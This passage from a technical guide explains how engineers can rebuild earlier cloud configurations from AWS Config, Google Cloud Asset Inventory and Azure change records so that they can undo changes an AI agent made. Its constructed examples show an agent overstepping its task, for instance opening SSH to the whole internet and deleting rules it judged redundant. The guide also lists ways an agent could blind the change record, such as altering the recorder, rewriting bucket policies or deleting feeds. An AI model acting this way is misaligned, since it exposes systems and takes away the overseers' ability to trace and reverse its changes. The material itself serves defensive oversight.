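If an agent deletes a whole stack, the stack's configuration item can give the engineer a more complete list of what was in it than the individual resource histories. The engineer has to get the settings of any resources that AWS Config doesn't support from the template. The template has the right values only if there was no drift, meaning nobody had changed the live resources without updating the code.

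### Keeping the recorder out of the agent's reach

An agent can also create recording gaps by changing the recorder, even without a harmful goal. If a company asks an agent to reduce its cloud bill, the agent may notice the charges for AWS Config. AWS presents daily recording as a way to reduce costs, and suggests excluding short-lived resources from recording to avoid the extra activity they cause. A single `put-configuration-recorder` command can switch the default for all resource types to daily. The agent might reasonably treat this change as part of its task, and then resize the virtual machines.

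The company can discover such a change afterwards. CloudTrail logs every call to AWS Config's API, including the one that changed the recorder. AWS Config also records the recorder's own settings by default, at no charge, and customers can't switch this resource type to daily recording. An engineer could use that record to restore the old settings. But this wouldn't recover the configurations that AWS Config failed to record in the meantime, so preventing the change is better.

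The agent's identity should not have permission to change, stop or delete the recorder, shorten the retention period, or edit the IAM role that AWS Config uses to read resources.

An S3 bucket's own policy can prevent AWS Config from reading the bucket. AWS tells customers who receive no change notifications for their buckets to check these policies. An agent could therefore stop AWS Config from recording a bucket by rewriting the bucket's policy, without changing the recorder itself. The earlier configuration item would still contain the old policy, but later changes to the bucket could be missing.

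The agent should also be unable to access the bucket that receives the history files and snapshots. Customers choose this bucket, and AWS allows several accounts to deliver files to the same one, so a company can put it in a separate account for which the agent has no credentials. The files there would also remain if the retention period were shortened.

None of these restrictions will work if the agent can edit IAM policies freely, because it could give itself the missing permissions. An agent that has to manage IAM needs a limit on the permissions it can grant, including to itself. Read access to the history is much less risky, and it lets the agent look up an earlier configuration when someone asks it to reverse its own change.

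## Google Cloud Asset Inventory: 35 days of resource metadata

Cloud Asset Inventory is Google Cloud's counterpart to AWS Config, but it doesn't require customers to start a recorder before it keeps any history. The *Cloud Asset Inventory documentation* describes a time series database with a five-week history of assets, Google's term for resources and the policies attached to them. AWS Config keeps its items for seven years by default, so noticing an agent's mistake quickly matters much more on Google Cloud.

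### Versions and their windows

Cloud Asset Inventory returns a resource's history as a series of versions, each with a time window in which Google Cloud observed the resource in that state. The sample response in Google Cloud's *Get asset histories* shows two versions of a virtual machine, and the later window starts at the same microsecond the earlier one ends. An AWS configuration item has only a capture time, so an engineer has to look at the next item to see how long a configuration lasted.

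Suppose the company with the shrunken virtual machine had run it on Compute Engine, Google Cloud's virtual machine service. On December 1 the agent stops the machine at 09:03, changes its machine type from `e2-standard-4` to the much smaller `e2-small` at 09:05, and starts it again at 09:06. The next day an engineer requests the history:

```
gcloud asset get-history \
  --project=shop-prod \
  --asset-names=//compute.googleapis.com/projects/shop-prod/zones/us-central1-a/instances/app-server \
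  --content-type=resource \
  --start-time="2026-11-27T00:00:00Z" \
  --end-time="2026-12-01T12:00:00Z"
```

The long asset name consists of the service, project, zone and machine name, which the engineer can copy from the audit log. A constructed response might contain these four versions, with the oldest first:

| Window starts | Window ends | `machineType` | `status` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 28, 14:20:31 | Dec 1, 09:03:20 | `e2-standard-4` | `RUNNING` |
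| Dec 1, 09:03:20 | Dec 1, 09:05:10 | `e2-standard-4` | `TERMINATED` (stopped) |
| Dec 1, 09:05:10 | Dec 1, 09:06:15 | `e2-small` | `TERMINATED` (stopped) |
| Dec 1, 09:06:15 | Still current | `e2-small` | `RUNNING` |

The before-state is the version whose window includes the time of the agent's first call. According to Google Cloud's *Package google.cloud.asset.v1*, a window excludes its start time and includes its end time. If the first call came at time T, and a window runs from s to e, the engineer wants the version for which

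s < T ≤ e

If T is 09:03:00, only the first version qualifies. An engineer who used the time of the resize, 09:05:00, would get the second version, which has the right size but is switched off.

The windows show when Google Cloud observed a state, which may be slightly later than when the state began. If a colleague changed the machine at 09:02:55 and Google Cloud observed the change at 09:03:05, this rule would select the version from before the colleague's change. The engineer can catch the error by checking the audit log for other calls in the minutes before T.

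Each version also has an `updateTime`, but it equals the end of the window in Google's sample history and the start of the window in a sample change notification. A script should therefore select versions by their windows.

A script can get the before-states of up to 100 resources more simply, with one request to the underlying `batchGetAssetsHistory` method. The request should give the time of the agent's first call as the end time and omit the start time. According to Google Cloud's reference page, *Method*, such a request returns the resources as they were at the end time. If the agent worked for several hours, using a separate time for each resource is safer, because colleagues may have changed some of them after the agent began.

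Google Cloud's Go sample program sets the start time to the present, and its Python sample sets no times, so both should return only the current configuration. An engineer who copied either one during an incident would retrieve the agent's version. For one or two resources, the console may be quicker, because its "Change history" tab can show the differences between two versions.

### Content types: settings, permissions and organization policies

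The command above includes `--content-type=resource`. Without it, the engineer would get only basic information, such as the machine's name, when it last changed and which project it belongs to. Each request can ask for one content type:

| Content type | What it adds |
|---|---|
| `RESOURCE` | The resource's settings, such as machine type, disks and network |
| `IAM_POLICY` | The access policy set on the resource |
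| `ORG_POLICY` | Organization policies in the older format |
| `ACCESS_POLICY` | Policies from Access Context Manager, which restricts access by context, such as network or device |
| `OS_INVENTORY` | The operating system and installed packages |
| `RELATIONSHIP` | Links to other resources, such as a machine's disk |

Google Cloud provides `RELATIONSHIP` data only to customers with certain paid security tiers or Gemini Cloud Assist. Other customers can still find a machine's disks and networks in the `RESOURCE` data.

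The `RESOURCE` history contains the virtual machine's settings but not its access policy. If the agent also gave someone a role on the machine, the engineer would have to make a second request, for `IAM_POLICY`, to see the earlier policy.

The second request also has to be for the history of the resource named in the `SetIamPolicy` log entry, which may not be the resource someone gained access to. Google Cloud combines the policy set on a resource with those set on its project, folders and organization, so an agent could give someone access to a machine by changing the project's policy without changing the machine's own.

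The history of access policies can have gaps because the API returns a version only for periods when the resource and its policy both existed. If a storage bucket had no policy until the agent granted the first role, the history starts with the agent's policy. The engineer then has no earlier policy to restore and should remove the grant instead.

According to Google Cloud's *Asset types*, access policy data can also be about 36 hours late. If the agent changed a policy at 09:05 on a Tuesday, the history might not include the change until Wednesday evening. The audit log, which records the difference between the old and new policies, is a better source for an urgent reversal. The engineer can check the result against the history later.

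Organization policies limit how people can configure resources, for example by controlling which virtual machines can have external IP addresses. They exist in two formats, and the `ORG_POLICY` content type returns only the older one. In the newer format, each policy is a separate asset of type `orgpolicy.googleapis.com/Policy`, which Google Cloud tells customers to query with the `RESOURCE` content type. An engineer who requested only `ORG_POLICY` for a project could miss a restriction that an agent had changed in the newer format.

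### The 35-day limit in three cases

How the limit works depends on whether someone changed or deleted the resource, and when:

| Case | History of settings | History of access policy |
|---|---|---|
| Old resource, changed yesterday | Old and new versions | Old policy; new one possibly delayed |
| Resource deleted yesterday | Last version, then an entry marked as deleted | Last policy, with nothing after the deletion |
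| Resource changed 36 days ago | Only the changed version | Only the changed policy |

In the first case, a virtual machine had run unchanged since 2023 until an agent resized it yesterday. The API returns every version whose window overlaps the requested period. The old version's window lasted until yesterday, so the engineer can retrieve that version. Google Cloud's exports support this conclusion because they can reproduce a project's state at any time in the past 35 days, which would be impossible without the older versions of resources that have since changed.

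In the second case, the history of settings includes live and deleted states. The entry for the deletion has `deleted` set to `true`, and the engineer needs the version before it. Live versions in Google's sample responses don't have this field, so a script should treat a missing value as false. Google Cloud's reference also lists an `INVALID_ARGUMENT` error for an asset that doesn't exist. Because the history covers deleted resources, a machine deleted yesterday shouldn't cause this error, but a misspelled name would.

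The asset name of a Compute Engine machine ends with a name its owner chose, so a replacement can have the same asset name as the original. If the agent deleted `app-server` and created another machine called `app-server` in the same zone, the history under that name may contain both. The engineer can tell them apart by the `id` and `creationTimestamp` in their metadata.

Google Cloud treats the deletion of a whole project differently, allowing 30 days to undo a shutdown. According to Google Cloud's *Monitor asset changes with Pub/Sub*, the `deleted` field isn't set until the deletion is permanent. Until then, the project's `lifecycleState` is `DELETE_REQUESTED`. If an agent shuts down a project, the engineer should try cancelling the shutdown before rebuilding from the history.

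In the third case, the smaller machine works well until a quarterly report runs out of memory on January 6, 36 days after the resize. A request's start and end times must both fall within the past 35 days, and the window with the old size ended on December 1. The old version was therefore available only until the morning of January 5. A valid request now returns only `e2-small`, just as it would for a machine that had always been that size.

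If the agent had deleted the machine instead, its old configuration would be unavailable on day 36. It is unclear from Google's reference whether a request that day would return a deleted entry or an error.

### Exports to BigQuery and Cloud Storage

Teams can keep records for longer than 35 days by exporting them from Cloud Asset Inventory to Cloud Storage, Google's file storage service, or BigQuery, its data warehouse. Each export is a snapshot of the assets in a project, folder or organization at one time. Google Cloud estimates that an export usually finishes within five minutes, except for very large collections of assets.

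The snapshot can show any time in the past 35 days, which is useful when an agent has changed hundreds of resources. With one request, the engineer can export the settings of everything in the project as of 09:03 on December 1, including machines that the agent deleted later that day. Access policies need a second export because each export, like each history request, covers one content type. An engineer who learns of a problem on day 34 should run both exports before deciding what to restore.

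Exports of very recent states are less reliable because delays in collecting and indexing the data can make the same query return different results for a while. Google Cloud doesn't specify how long this lasts, so the engineer should repeat an export of this morning's state later in the day.

The export stores each resource's settings in a single column of JSON text, according to Google Cloud's *Export asset metadata to BigQuery*. The team can instead export each resource type to its own table, with separate columns for individual settings, which makes it easier to find every machine that had a particular size.

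New exports can overwrite old ones. With the `force` option, each export to an ordinary BigQuery table overwrites the last. A table partitioned by date keeps each day's data separate, but with `force`, a second export on the same day still overwrites the first, so a team that exported every hour would end up with one snapshot a day. Without `force`, BigQuery adds the new data to the partition. An export to a single Cloud Storage file normally overwrites an existing file with the same name, so the name should include the date and time.

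Regular exports don't preserve every version. If a colleague enlarges a machine and an agent shrinks it later the same day, the exports from the midnights before and after both miss the larger size. AWS's daily recording would miss it too. The second export includes the time of the agent's change, because that was the machine's last update, but not the time of the colleague's. The engineer can get the missing version from the history for 35 days, after which only the two exports remain.

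A team could schedule a weekly `QueryAssets` query, which might save intermediate versions before they expire. The operation runs SQL queries on asset metadata as it was during a period of up to seven days, and can save the results to BigQuery. The team would need to check the results, because a query for a period without data succeeds and returns no rows.

### Change feeds with the prior version

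A feed sends a message through Pub/Sub, Google's messaging service, each time a resource the team has selected changes. The message can include the resource's state before the change. In Google Cloud's sample message for a storage bucket, `asset` contains the new metadata and `priorAsset` contains the previous metadata. Only feeds fill in `priorAsset`, so an engineer using a history request has to find the earlier version by its time window.

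Messages about deletions appear to include the prior version too. One of Google Cloud's example filters selects deleted buckets with a certain label by checking the label in the prior version. The message about a deleted bucket should therefore contain the settings needed to create a replacement, though not the bucket's files.

A script that stores these messages should check the `priorAssetState` field:

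- `PRESENT` means that the prior version is in the message.
- `DOES_NOT_EXIST` means that this is the resource's first known state.
- `DELETED` means that the prior state was a deletion.
- `INVALID` means that Google Cloud failed to include the prior version. The script should request it from the history before the 35 days are over.

A feed started shortly before an agent begins can still capture resources' starting configurations, because the first message about each change includes the prior version. A new feed can take up to 10 minutes to start working, so the team should create it more than 10 minutes before the agent's first call. The feed also needs the `RESOURCE` or `IAM_POLICY` content type, because otherwise its messages contain only basic information.

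The team has to store the messages somewhere permanent, such as a BigQuery table. The program that stores them has to handle the first message differently, because it is a plain welcome text rather than a record of a change.

Filters can drop messages that the team will need. If a filter refers to a field that a resource doesn't have, Google Cloud logs an error and sends no notification. A feed used as a record for reversals is better without filters, even if it produces more messages.

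A feed and a series of exports work well together. The feed preserves short-lived versions that fall between two exports. An export includes resources that haven't changed, so it can supply a complete list of what existed. It also limits the gap in the record if a feed message goes missing. By default, Google Cloud logs failures to publish feed messages.

An agent with sufficient permissions could stop the record by deleting the feed or by permanently deleting the project where the feed was created, because that project contains the service account that publishes the messages. The team can create a feed for a whole folder or organization, and keep the service account and message topic in a project that the agent can't change. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Asset Inventory release notes* (2026), feeds have been a supported resource type since January 2025, so the engineer can look up a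 deleted feed's settings in the history.

Google has suggested using feeds for automatic reversals since the beta release of feeds. *Cloud Asset Inventory product updates* (Yang, 2019) describes an example where a change to an access policy triggers an email and a small program that reverts the change. This is riskier when people and agents share a project, because the feed's message doesn't identify who made the change, so the program could reverse a colleague's legitimate grant. Feeds are also a poor way to cut off unwanted access quickly, because notifications of access policy changes can be delayed by 36 hours.

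### Supported types and freshness

Cloud Asset Inventory covers resource types from more than a hundred services, including Compute Engine, Cloud Storage, Cloud DNS and BigQuery. Google Cloud says almost all updates are available within minutes. It promises only "best-effort consistency" for historical data and warns the service can occasionally miss an update.

Cloud Asset Inventory's history has included DNS records since May 2025, unlike AWS Config's. An engineer using Cloud DNS can therefore look up the address a website had before an agent changed it.

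Google continued to add resource types in 2026. It added BigQuery routines, which are functions and procedures stored in the data warehouse, in January. Proxies in Apigee, Google's service for managing APIs, followed in February, and more Apigee types on May 21. A late addition matters less in Cloud Asset Inventory than in AWS Config, because the history never goes back more than 35 days. About five weeks after Google starts recording a type, its history should be as long as any other type's.

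The bigger problem is a group of services whose change history "might be incomplete", in Google Cloud's words. Google Cloud synchronizes their data only every seven hours, and if a synchronization fails, the data stays out of date until the next successful one. The group includes:

- Cloud SQL, the managed database service
- Secret Manager, which stores passwords and keys
- Cloud Run functions, which run customers' code on demand
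- Vertex AI, Google's platform for AI models
- Dataflow and Workflows, which run data processing jobs and sequences of tasks

If a colleague and an agent both change a Cloud SQL database between two synchronizations, the history may lack the colleague's version.

If each synchronization captures only the latest state, the model from the previous section gives a rough estimate of the risk. With one other change a day, r is 7/24, or about 0.29 changes per interval, and the exact before-state is on record 87% of the time. With five other changes a day, this falls to 53%. Before an agent works on one of these services, the team should save the current settings through the service's own API.

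Data from version 1 of the IAM API, which manages service accounts and custom roles, can be up to seven days old. If an agent removed permissions from a custom role, the history might still show the old permissions for up to a week. An engineer could use that record to restore them, but a script that used the history to check whether the reversal worked could get the wrong result.

### Missing and duplicated fields

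The settings in the history aren't always complete. Google Cloud removes some sensitive fields, which its reference doesn't list. If it has also cut off part of an asset's content, the entry has an exception of type `TRUNCATION`. A script should check for this exception before using a version.

The history doesn't mark fields that have been removed from it. A replacement built from the history could therefore lack a password or key that the original had, and an update that replaces the whole resource might clear a value that is still correct. A team can find these fields in advance by comparing the newest version in the history with what the service's own API returns for that resource.

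The metadata for some services has gaps. For Service Usage, which controls which APIs a project can use, the `config` field isn't supported yet. For Secret Manager, the location field doesn't show where Google Cloud replicates a secret, so the engineer has to use the replication field.

Other entries contain the same setting twice. According to Google Cloud's *Legacy fields*, some Compute Engine resources have both a current and an older name for the same field, and the older name isn't in the API's published schema. An engineer who sent the whole record back could include fields that the API doesn't recognize. Most entries link to the schema, which a script can use to remove such fields first.

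### Folders, activation and the caller

Customers can request asset history for a project or an organization, but not for a folder, which groups several projects. Exports and feeds do work for folders. If an agent worked in ten projects in one folder, an engineer reversing its changes has to make ten project requests or one request for the whole organization. The organization request requires permission to read the organization's assets, which an engineer on one team may not have.

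It is less certain whether the history includes changes from before a customer started using Cloud Asset Inventory. Google Cloud tells customers to enable the API in the project from which they run commands, which can differ from the project that contains the resources. This suggests that Google Cloud collects the data even if the API is not enabled in the resources' own project. But it does not promise in its instructions that the history includes changes from before activation. A team can test this in a project that has never used the API by changing a resource, waiting a day, enabling the API, and requesting the history. Enabling the API in advance is still sensible because it saves a step during an incident.

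The history doesn't record who made a change. Google Cloud's *google.cloud.asset v1.types.Asset* lists every field in an asset record. The record has a field for the time of the last update, but none for the caller or the operation. Neither the window nor the prior version in a feed message includes the caller. If an agent and a colleague both changed the machine on December 1, the engineer needs the audit log to find out which version was the agent's.

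## Azure resource changes: 14 days of changed properties

Azure's change records list only the properties that changed in an update, with their old and new values, whereas AWS Config and Cloud Asset Inventory keep whole configurations. To get the rest of an earlier configuration, an engineer has to start with the current one and work backwards through the changes. Azure keeps the records for 14 days, and they contain almost nothing about the settings of a resource that an agent deleted.

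### How Azure creates a change record

Azure Resource Manager handles Azure's control plane calls. When an agent resizes a virtual machine, Resource Manager notifies Azure Resource Graph, the query service, which updates its copy of the machine's settings. Azure then attaches a change record to the machine. According to Microsoft, Resource Graph gets the settings by sending a `GET` request to the latest non-preview API for the resource type, so its copy may lack properties that exist only in a preview API.

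Resource Graph also scans all resources regularly, in case it missed a notification or something changed outside Resource Manager. Microsoft doesn't specify how often.

Change records should be available in less than five minutes, though Microsoft warns that some details may appear before others. A script that reads a record immediately after a change should therefore read it again a few minutes later. Microsoft says Azure collects the changes automatically for every subscription (the account unit that contains resources), at no extra cost. On AWS, customers have to start a recorder first.

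### Reading one record

Microsoft's documentation includes a sample record for a virtual machine that someone updated on June 12, 2024:

| Field | Value in the sample | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| `targetResourceId` | A path ending in `virtualMachines/myVM` | The resource that changed |
| `targetResourceType` | `microsoft.compute/virtualmachines` | Its resource type |
| `changeType` | `Update` | Creation, update or deletion |
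| `timestamp` | 13:26:17 UTC | The time of the change |
| `changedBy` | `john@contoso.com` | The person or application that made the change |
| `changedByType` | `User` | The kind of caller |
| `clientType` | `Azure Portal` | The program the caller used |
| `operation` | `microsoft.compute/virtualmachines/write` | The permission the caller used |
| `correlationId` | An ID | The operation that the change belongs to |
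| `previousResourceSnapshotId` and `newResourceSnapshotId` | Two IDs | Azure's snapshots from before and after the change |
| `changesCount` | 2 | How many properties changed |
| `changes` | Two properties | Their previous and new values |

One of the two changed properties is `tags.key1`, which went from `null` to `NewTagValue` because someone added a tag. The other is `properties.provisioningState`, a progress status that only Azure can set, which went from `Updating` to `Succeeded`. To reverse the update, an engineer would remove the tag and ignore the status.

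Microsoft's *Changes*, the reference for the API that lists one resource's records, includes a `changeCategory` field that labels the status change `System` and the tag change `User`. The 2024 sample doesn't have this field, so a script may need its own list of properties to ignore.

A script also has to convert the values, because the API returns them all as text. The `null` in the sample is the string "null", so a script that copied it literally would set the machine's tag to "null" instead of removing the tag.

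The `operation` field also may not show whether a machine was created or updated. It contains the permission that the caller used, and a permission such as `write` can cover both. Microsoft recommends using `changeType` to tell them apart.

The fields for the caller and client have been generally available since June 2024, as Carter (2024), in *Announcing the General Availability of Change Actor*, reported. If the agent has its own identity, `changedBy` can contain its application ID. The filters in Microsoft's *View resource changes in the Azure portal (preview)* can then separate its changes from those of colleagues. But these fields sometimes have less useful values:

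- `Unknown` means that Azure received information about the client but didn't recognize it.
- `Unspecified` means that Azure had no information about the caller or the client.
- `System` means that the change came from a background process on Azure's platform, with no link to a user's action.

In April 2024, Microsoft's *Change Analysis* warned that `Unspecified` may be more common for virtual machines, disks, network interfaces, public IP addresses and scale sets (groups of similar machines). An agent asked to cut costs is likely to change these resources. An engineer who searches only for the agent's ID could miss some of its changes, so it is safer to search by resource and time, then use the audit log to identify who made each change.

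### Working backwards from the current configuration

Suppose the company with the shrunken virtual machine runs it on Azure. A script switches the machine on and off at the times in its `schedule` tag. On December 1 the agent updates the machine twice, and Azure creates two change records:

| Time | Property | Previous value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:05 | `properties.hardwareProfile.vmSize` | `Standard_D4s_v5` | `Standard_D2s_v5` |
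| 09:05 | `tags.schedule` | `mon-fri 06-22, sat 08-12` | `mon-fri 08-18` |
| 11:40 | `properties.hardwareProfile.vmSize` | `Standard_D2s_v5` | `Standard_B2ls_v2` |
| 11:40 | `tags.reviewed` | `null` | `yes` |

The engineer can retrieve the records with a query in KQL, the language that Resource Graph uses:

```
resourcechanges
| extend changeTime = todatetime(properties.changeAttributes.timestamp),
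         target = tostring(properties.targetResourceId)
| where target endswith "/virtualMachines/app-server"
| where changeTime >= datetime(2026-12-01T09:00:00Z)
| order by changeTime desc
| project changeTime, properties.changeType, properties.changes
```

The engineer then takes a copy of the machine's current configuration and replaces the new values with the previous ones, starting with the newest record:

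| Property | Current value | After undoing 11:40 | After undoing 09:05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | `Standard_B2ls_v2` | `Standard_D2s_v5` | `Standard_D4s_v5` |
| `schedule` tag | `mon-fri 08-18` | `mon-fri 08-18` | `mon-fri 06-22, sat 08-12` |
| `reviewed` tag | `yes` | No such tag | No such tag |
| Disks and network | Current settings | Same | Same |

The last column is the before-state. The engineer does all this on the copy, so the real machine needs only one resize. The order matters because starting with the oldest record would give a final size of `Standard_D2s_v5`, an intermediate size the agent chose.

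In general, number the records from 1 (the agent's first change) to n (the newest). Let Cₙ be the current configuration and Cᵢ the configuration just after change i. For each property p,

Cᵢ₋₁(p) = the previous value in record i, if record i lists p
Cᵢ₋₁(p) = Cᵢ(p), otherwise

Repeating this until i = 1 gives C₀, the before-state. A property's value in C₀ is therefore the previous value in the oldest of these records that lists it. A property that no record lists keeps its current value.

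The calculation has to use every record since the agent's first change, including records of colleagues' changes. If a colleague attached a disk at 10:00, C₀ won't have that disk. To keep the disk, the engineer can write back only the properties that the agent changed.

The engineer should read the current configuration from the machine's own API, because Resource Graph's copy may be slightly out of date. The engineer should also wait for the records of the latest changes to appear. If the newest record is missing, the calculation starts from a configuration that doesn't match the remaining records.

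### Missing and truncated values

When working backwards, the engineer can also compare each record's new values with the configuration calculated so far before undoing that record. If they differ, a record is probably missing.

Suppose the 11:40 record is missing. The 09:05 record lists `Standard_D2s_v5` as the new size, but the machine is now a `Standard_B2ls_v2`, so the check fails. Undoing the 09:05 record would still restore the right size and schedule, but the `reviewed` tag would remain.

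If the 09:05 record is missing instead, the check passes because the new values in the 11:40 record match the live machine. Undoing those changes gives a size of `Standard_D2s_v5` and the agent's shorter schedule. This looks like a valid earlier configuration, but the machine is still too small. The engineer can catch the error by comparing the change records with the agent's calls in the audit log.

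The snapshot IDs might provide another check. The new snapshot ID in one record should match the previous snapshot ID in the next, so a mismatch would suggest a gap. However, the API reference's sample response shows a creation and an update of the same resource, and their IDs don't match. Those IDs may only be placeholders, so a team should try this check on real records first.

Azure can also cut off long values. Suppose it shortened the old schedule to `mon-fri 06-22`. This looks like a complete schedule, but restoring it would leave the machine off on Saturday mornings. The engineer would need to find the full value elsewhere, for example in the company's infrastructure as code.

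A record can include an `isTruncated` field to mark values that Azure has cut off. Microsoft doesn't say at what length this happens, and its sample marks the change from `Updating` to `Succeeded` as truncated, although both words are complete. The safest approach is for a script to stop if a value it needs is marked as truncated. It doesn't need a truncated value if an older record from the agent's work has the complete previous value of the same property.

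Some changes don't appear in the records. Azure doesn't list a property as a change when a new API version introduces it, and it leaves out new tags that have no value. If the agent added an empty tag called `temporary`, the reconstructed configuration would still have it.

Access permissions can hide records too. Resource Graph returns only resources that the engineer running the query can read, so a query across several subscriptions can leave out the ones they can't access, with no indication that the results are incomplete.

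### Deleted and recreated resources

When an agent deletes a resource, Azure creates a change record with a `changesCount` of 0 and none of the resource's properties. According to Microsoft's documentation as of May 2026, snapshots "are not currently supported for deleted resources". The engineer can find out which resource the agent deleted and when, but not how to rebuild it. AWS Config and Cloud Asset Inventory both keep the last configuration from before a deletion.

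Creation records don't list properties either. Microsoft says every property changes when a resource is created, so listing them all would produce too much noise. The omission is usually harmless because the engineer can read a new resource's settings from the resource itself.

The two omissions together cause trouble when an agent deletes a resource and creates another with the same name. An agent can do this without meaning to delete anything. Some settings can't change on an existing resource, and infrastructure-as-code tools such as Terraform then replace the whole resource. Suppose a colleague enlarged the virtual machine on November 24, and the agent replaced it on December 1:

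| Time | Event | `changeType` | Settings in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 24, 14:00 | Colleague enlarges the machine | `Update` | Size: `Standard_D2s_v5` to `Standard_D4s_v5` |
| Dec 1, 09:05 | Agent deletes the machine | `Delete` | None |
| Dec 1, 09:12 | Agent creates a smaller one with the same name | `Create` | None |

Working backwards fails here because the creation and deletion records contain no previous values. A script that treated them like updates would return the agent's new configuration as the before-state. If it continued back to November 24, it would set the size to `Standard_D2s_v5`, which the colleague had replaced a week before the deletion. A script should stop and report an error whenever it reaches a creation or deletion.

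Records of earlier updates may still provide a few settings. The new value in the November 24 record shows that the old machine was a `Standard_D4s_v5`, unless someone resized it again before the deletion. That record expires on December 8. The records don't include settings that hadn't changed in the 14 days before the search, such as the machine's network or operating system disk.

A team can close this gap by saving each resource's full configuration before the agent starts. If the agent or a colleague updates the machine before the deletion, the engineer can apply the new values from the update records to the saved configuration, oldest first. This gives the configuration just before the deletion, if no record is missing or truncated.

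A few Azure services have built-in recovery for deleted resources. According to Microsoft, customers can recover a deleted Azure AI services resource within 48 hours, unless someone has purged it. If the agent also deleted the resource group that contained it, the engineer has to recreate the group first, because Azure can't recover resource groups. An agent with permission to delete these resources shouldn't also have permission to purge them.

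### Changes that Azure doesn't record

Azure keeps these records for 14 days, compared with Google Cloud's 35. If the agent resized the machine on the morning of December 1, the record with the old size is available only until the morning of December 15.

Change records also don't cover the data plane. Azure records the deletion of a storage account, but not changes to rows in the account's tables.

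App Service, Azure's service for hosting web applications, records some changes to an application, but not changes to its files or configuration. If an agent changes the setting that contains an application's database address and the application stops working, the engineer can't get the old address from the change records. The team should therefore save these settings before the agent starts.

Azure records changes in separate tables. The `resourcechanges` table covers most resources, and `resourcecontainerchanges` covers the containers that hold them, such as subscriptions and resource groups. According to Microsoft's *Track Azure Firewall rule set changes*, `networkresourcechanges` covers changes to the rules of Azure Firewall, a managed network firewall. An engineer who searched only `resourcechanges` could wrongly conclude that the agent hadn't changed any firewall rules.

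### Keeping records for longer

Microsoft suggests using Azure Logic Apps, a service for automated tasks, to run a Resource Graph query and export the results to a store such as Log Analytics, where the team chooses how long to keep them. If the task runs every day, each query should cover more than the last 24 hours, so that one failed run doesn't leave a gap. The team can remove the resulting duplicates by record ID.

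The exported records still contain only differences. To reconstruct a configuration from six months ago, an engineer would need every record of a change to the relevant properties since then. Saving full configurations regularly makes this easier, because the engineer can start from the nearest saved copy.

Azure can also send out a resource's whole configuration when it changes. Microsoft's *Azure Resource Notifications* describes messages that Event Grid, Azure's event service, sends after a resource is created, updated or deleted. Creation and update messages include the resource's `properties`. Deletion messages don't, so the engineer needs the last message from before the deletion. That message won't exist if the resource wasn't created or updated after the team subscribed, which is another reason to save the full configuration at the start.

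Microsoft's *Subscribe to Azure Resource Management events in Event Grid (Preview)* includes a command that sends these messages for virtual machines to an event hub, a data-streaming service. The team also needs a program that stores them permanently where the agent can't delete them. The messages don't identify the caller, and Event Grid doesn't support every resource type in Resource Graph.

Even these messages may not be enough to recreate a resource. Microsoft's sample message, for a new storage account, contains the account's encryption, network and public access settings, but not its `sku`, which sets performance and redundancy, or its `kind`. Azure requires both to create a storage account and keeps them outside `properties`. The sample also has `1` for a public access setting that the storage API expects as `true`. A team should try recreating a test resource from a stored message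 before relying on this method.

### Which of Azure's change APIs to use

Microsoft has offered several ways to look up changes, and some instructions online describe ones that no longer work.

The first version of Azure's resource changes API dates from 2019, when Microsoft's *Introducing new Azure Resource Graph functionality* announced a `fetchPropertyChanges` option that added the changed properties to each record. Microsoft's *ResourceChangeData interface* describes a change in this older API as a pair of snapshots from before and after. A second call, `resourceChangeDetails`, returned the content of both, according to Microsoft's *ResourceChangeDataAfterSnapshot interface*. Another preview call, `ResourcesHistory`, listed all of a resource's snapshots over a period, as the Go package site pkg.go.dev (2021) documents. With a full snapshot from before the change, an engineer wouldn't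 have to reconstruct the earlier configuration from the changed properties.

Microsoft later built the current change tables on a new system. This system stores each change when it happens, according to an announcement reposted by Patrik (*Public preview*). The older calls remained in preview. In March 2026, Waghmare (*Azure Resource Graph*) asked on Microsoft's help forum how the change tables differed from `resourceChangeDetails` and whether the tables were safe for production use. A volunteer moderator replied that the tables were generally available and agreed that `resourceChangeDetails` returns the old and new values for a single change.

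The older call failed for another customer the same day. Shaybet (2026), in *I have server error when query the change analysis service*, used the call to look up the settings of a newly created resource and received an internal server error. A different API had returned no changes for new resources, which is consistent with Microsoft's documentation. The older call may still work elsewhere, but a team shouldn't depend on it for reversals.

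The reply to Shaybet, which a Microsoft moderator drafted with AI, suggested registering `Microsoft.ChangeAnalysis`. That resource provider belonged to a third product, Azure Monitor Change Analysis, which also used Resource Graph data. Microsoft's *Troubleshoot Change Analysis (classic)* gave the product's retirement date as October 31, 2025, and Microsoft has since confirmed the retirement. According to Microsoft, the retired service could show changes to a web application's settings, files and environment variables, but its replacement cannot. The portal's current Change Analysis page has nearly the same name but uses the Resource Graph tables.

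Microsoft also lists a newer snapshot API, `Microsoft.Resources/snapshots`, among the current ways to get change data. It might return the full configuration from before an update. But the preview definition from Microsoft (2022) lists only a snapshot's name, so a team would have to request a snapshot to check what it contains.

| Method | What it returns | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Resource Graph's change tables | Old and new values of changed properties, across many resources | Generally available; the best choice |
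| `Microsoft.Resources/changes` | The same kind of record, for one resource | Current |
| `Microsoft.Resources/snapshots` | Snapshots of one resource, but not a deleted one | Listed as current; test the contents first |
| `resourceChangeDetails` | Snapshots from before and after one change | Old preview; unreliable |
| Azure Monitor Change Analysis (classic) | Resource changes and web application settings | Retired |

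## Restoring a firewall an agent edited, step by step

An engineer can restore the shrunken virtual machine's earlier configuration by setting one value with one API call. An AWS security group is harder to restore because it can contain many rules edited by several people, and a mistake can block customers or let in attackers.

### The rules before and after

In this constructed example, an online shop's web servers use a security group called `web` (`sg-0a1b2c3d4e5f60718`). On December 1 the company asks an agent to find out why its deployment tool can't reach the servers over SSH, a protocol for logging in to machines remotely. At 10:02 the agent opens port 22, which SSH uses, to the whole internet. It then removes the office's SSH rule, which now looks redundant, and a rule for port 9100, which it assumes is unused. At 11:30 an employee adds a rule for a new payment provider. An engineer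 notices the open port at noon.

| Inbound rule | Purpose | 10:00 | 10:05 | 12:00 | Wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port 443 from `0.0.0.0/0` | Customers' web traffic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Port 22 from `203.0.113.0/24` | SSH from the office | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Port 9100 from the `monitoring` group | Health checks | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Port 22 from `0.0.0.0/0` | The agent's fix | No | Yes | Yes | No |
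| Port 8443 from `198.51.100.0/24` | Payment provider | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The source `0.0.0.0/0` means every IPv4 address, and a range ending in `/24` contains 256 addresses. Security group rules only allow traffic, and their order makes no difference, so the engineer can treat them as a set. At no point that day did the security group have the set of rules the engineer wants.

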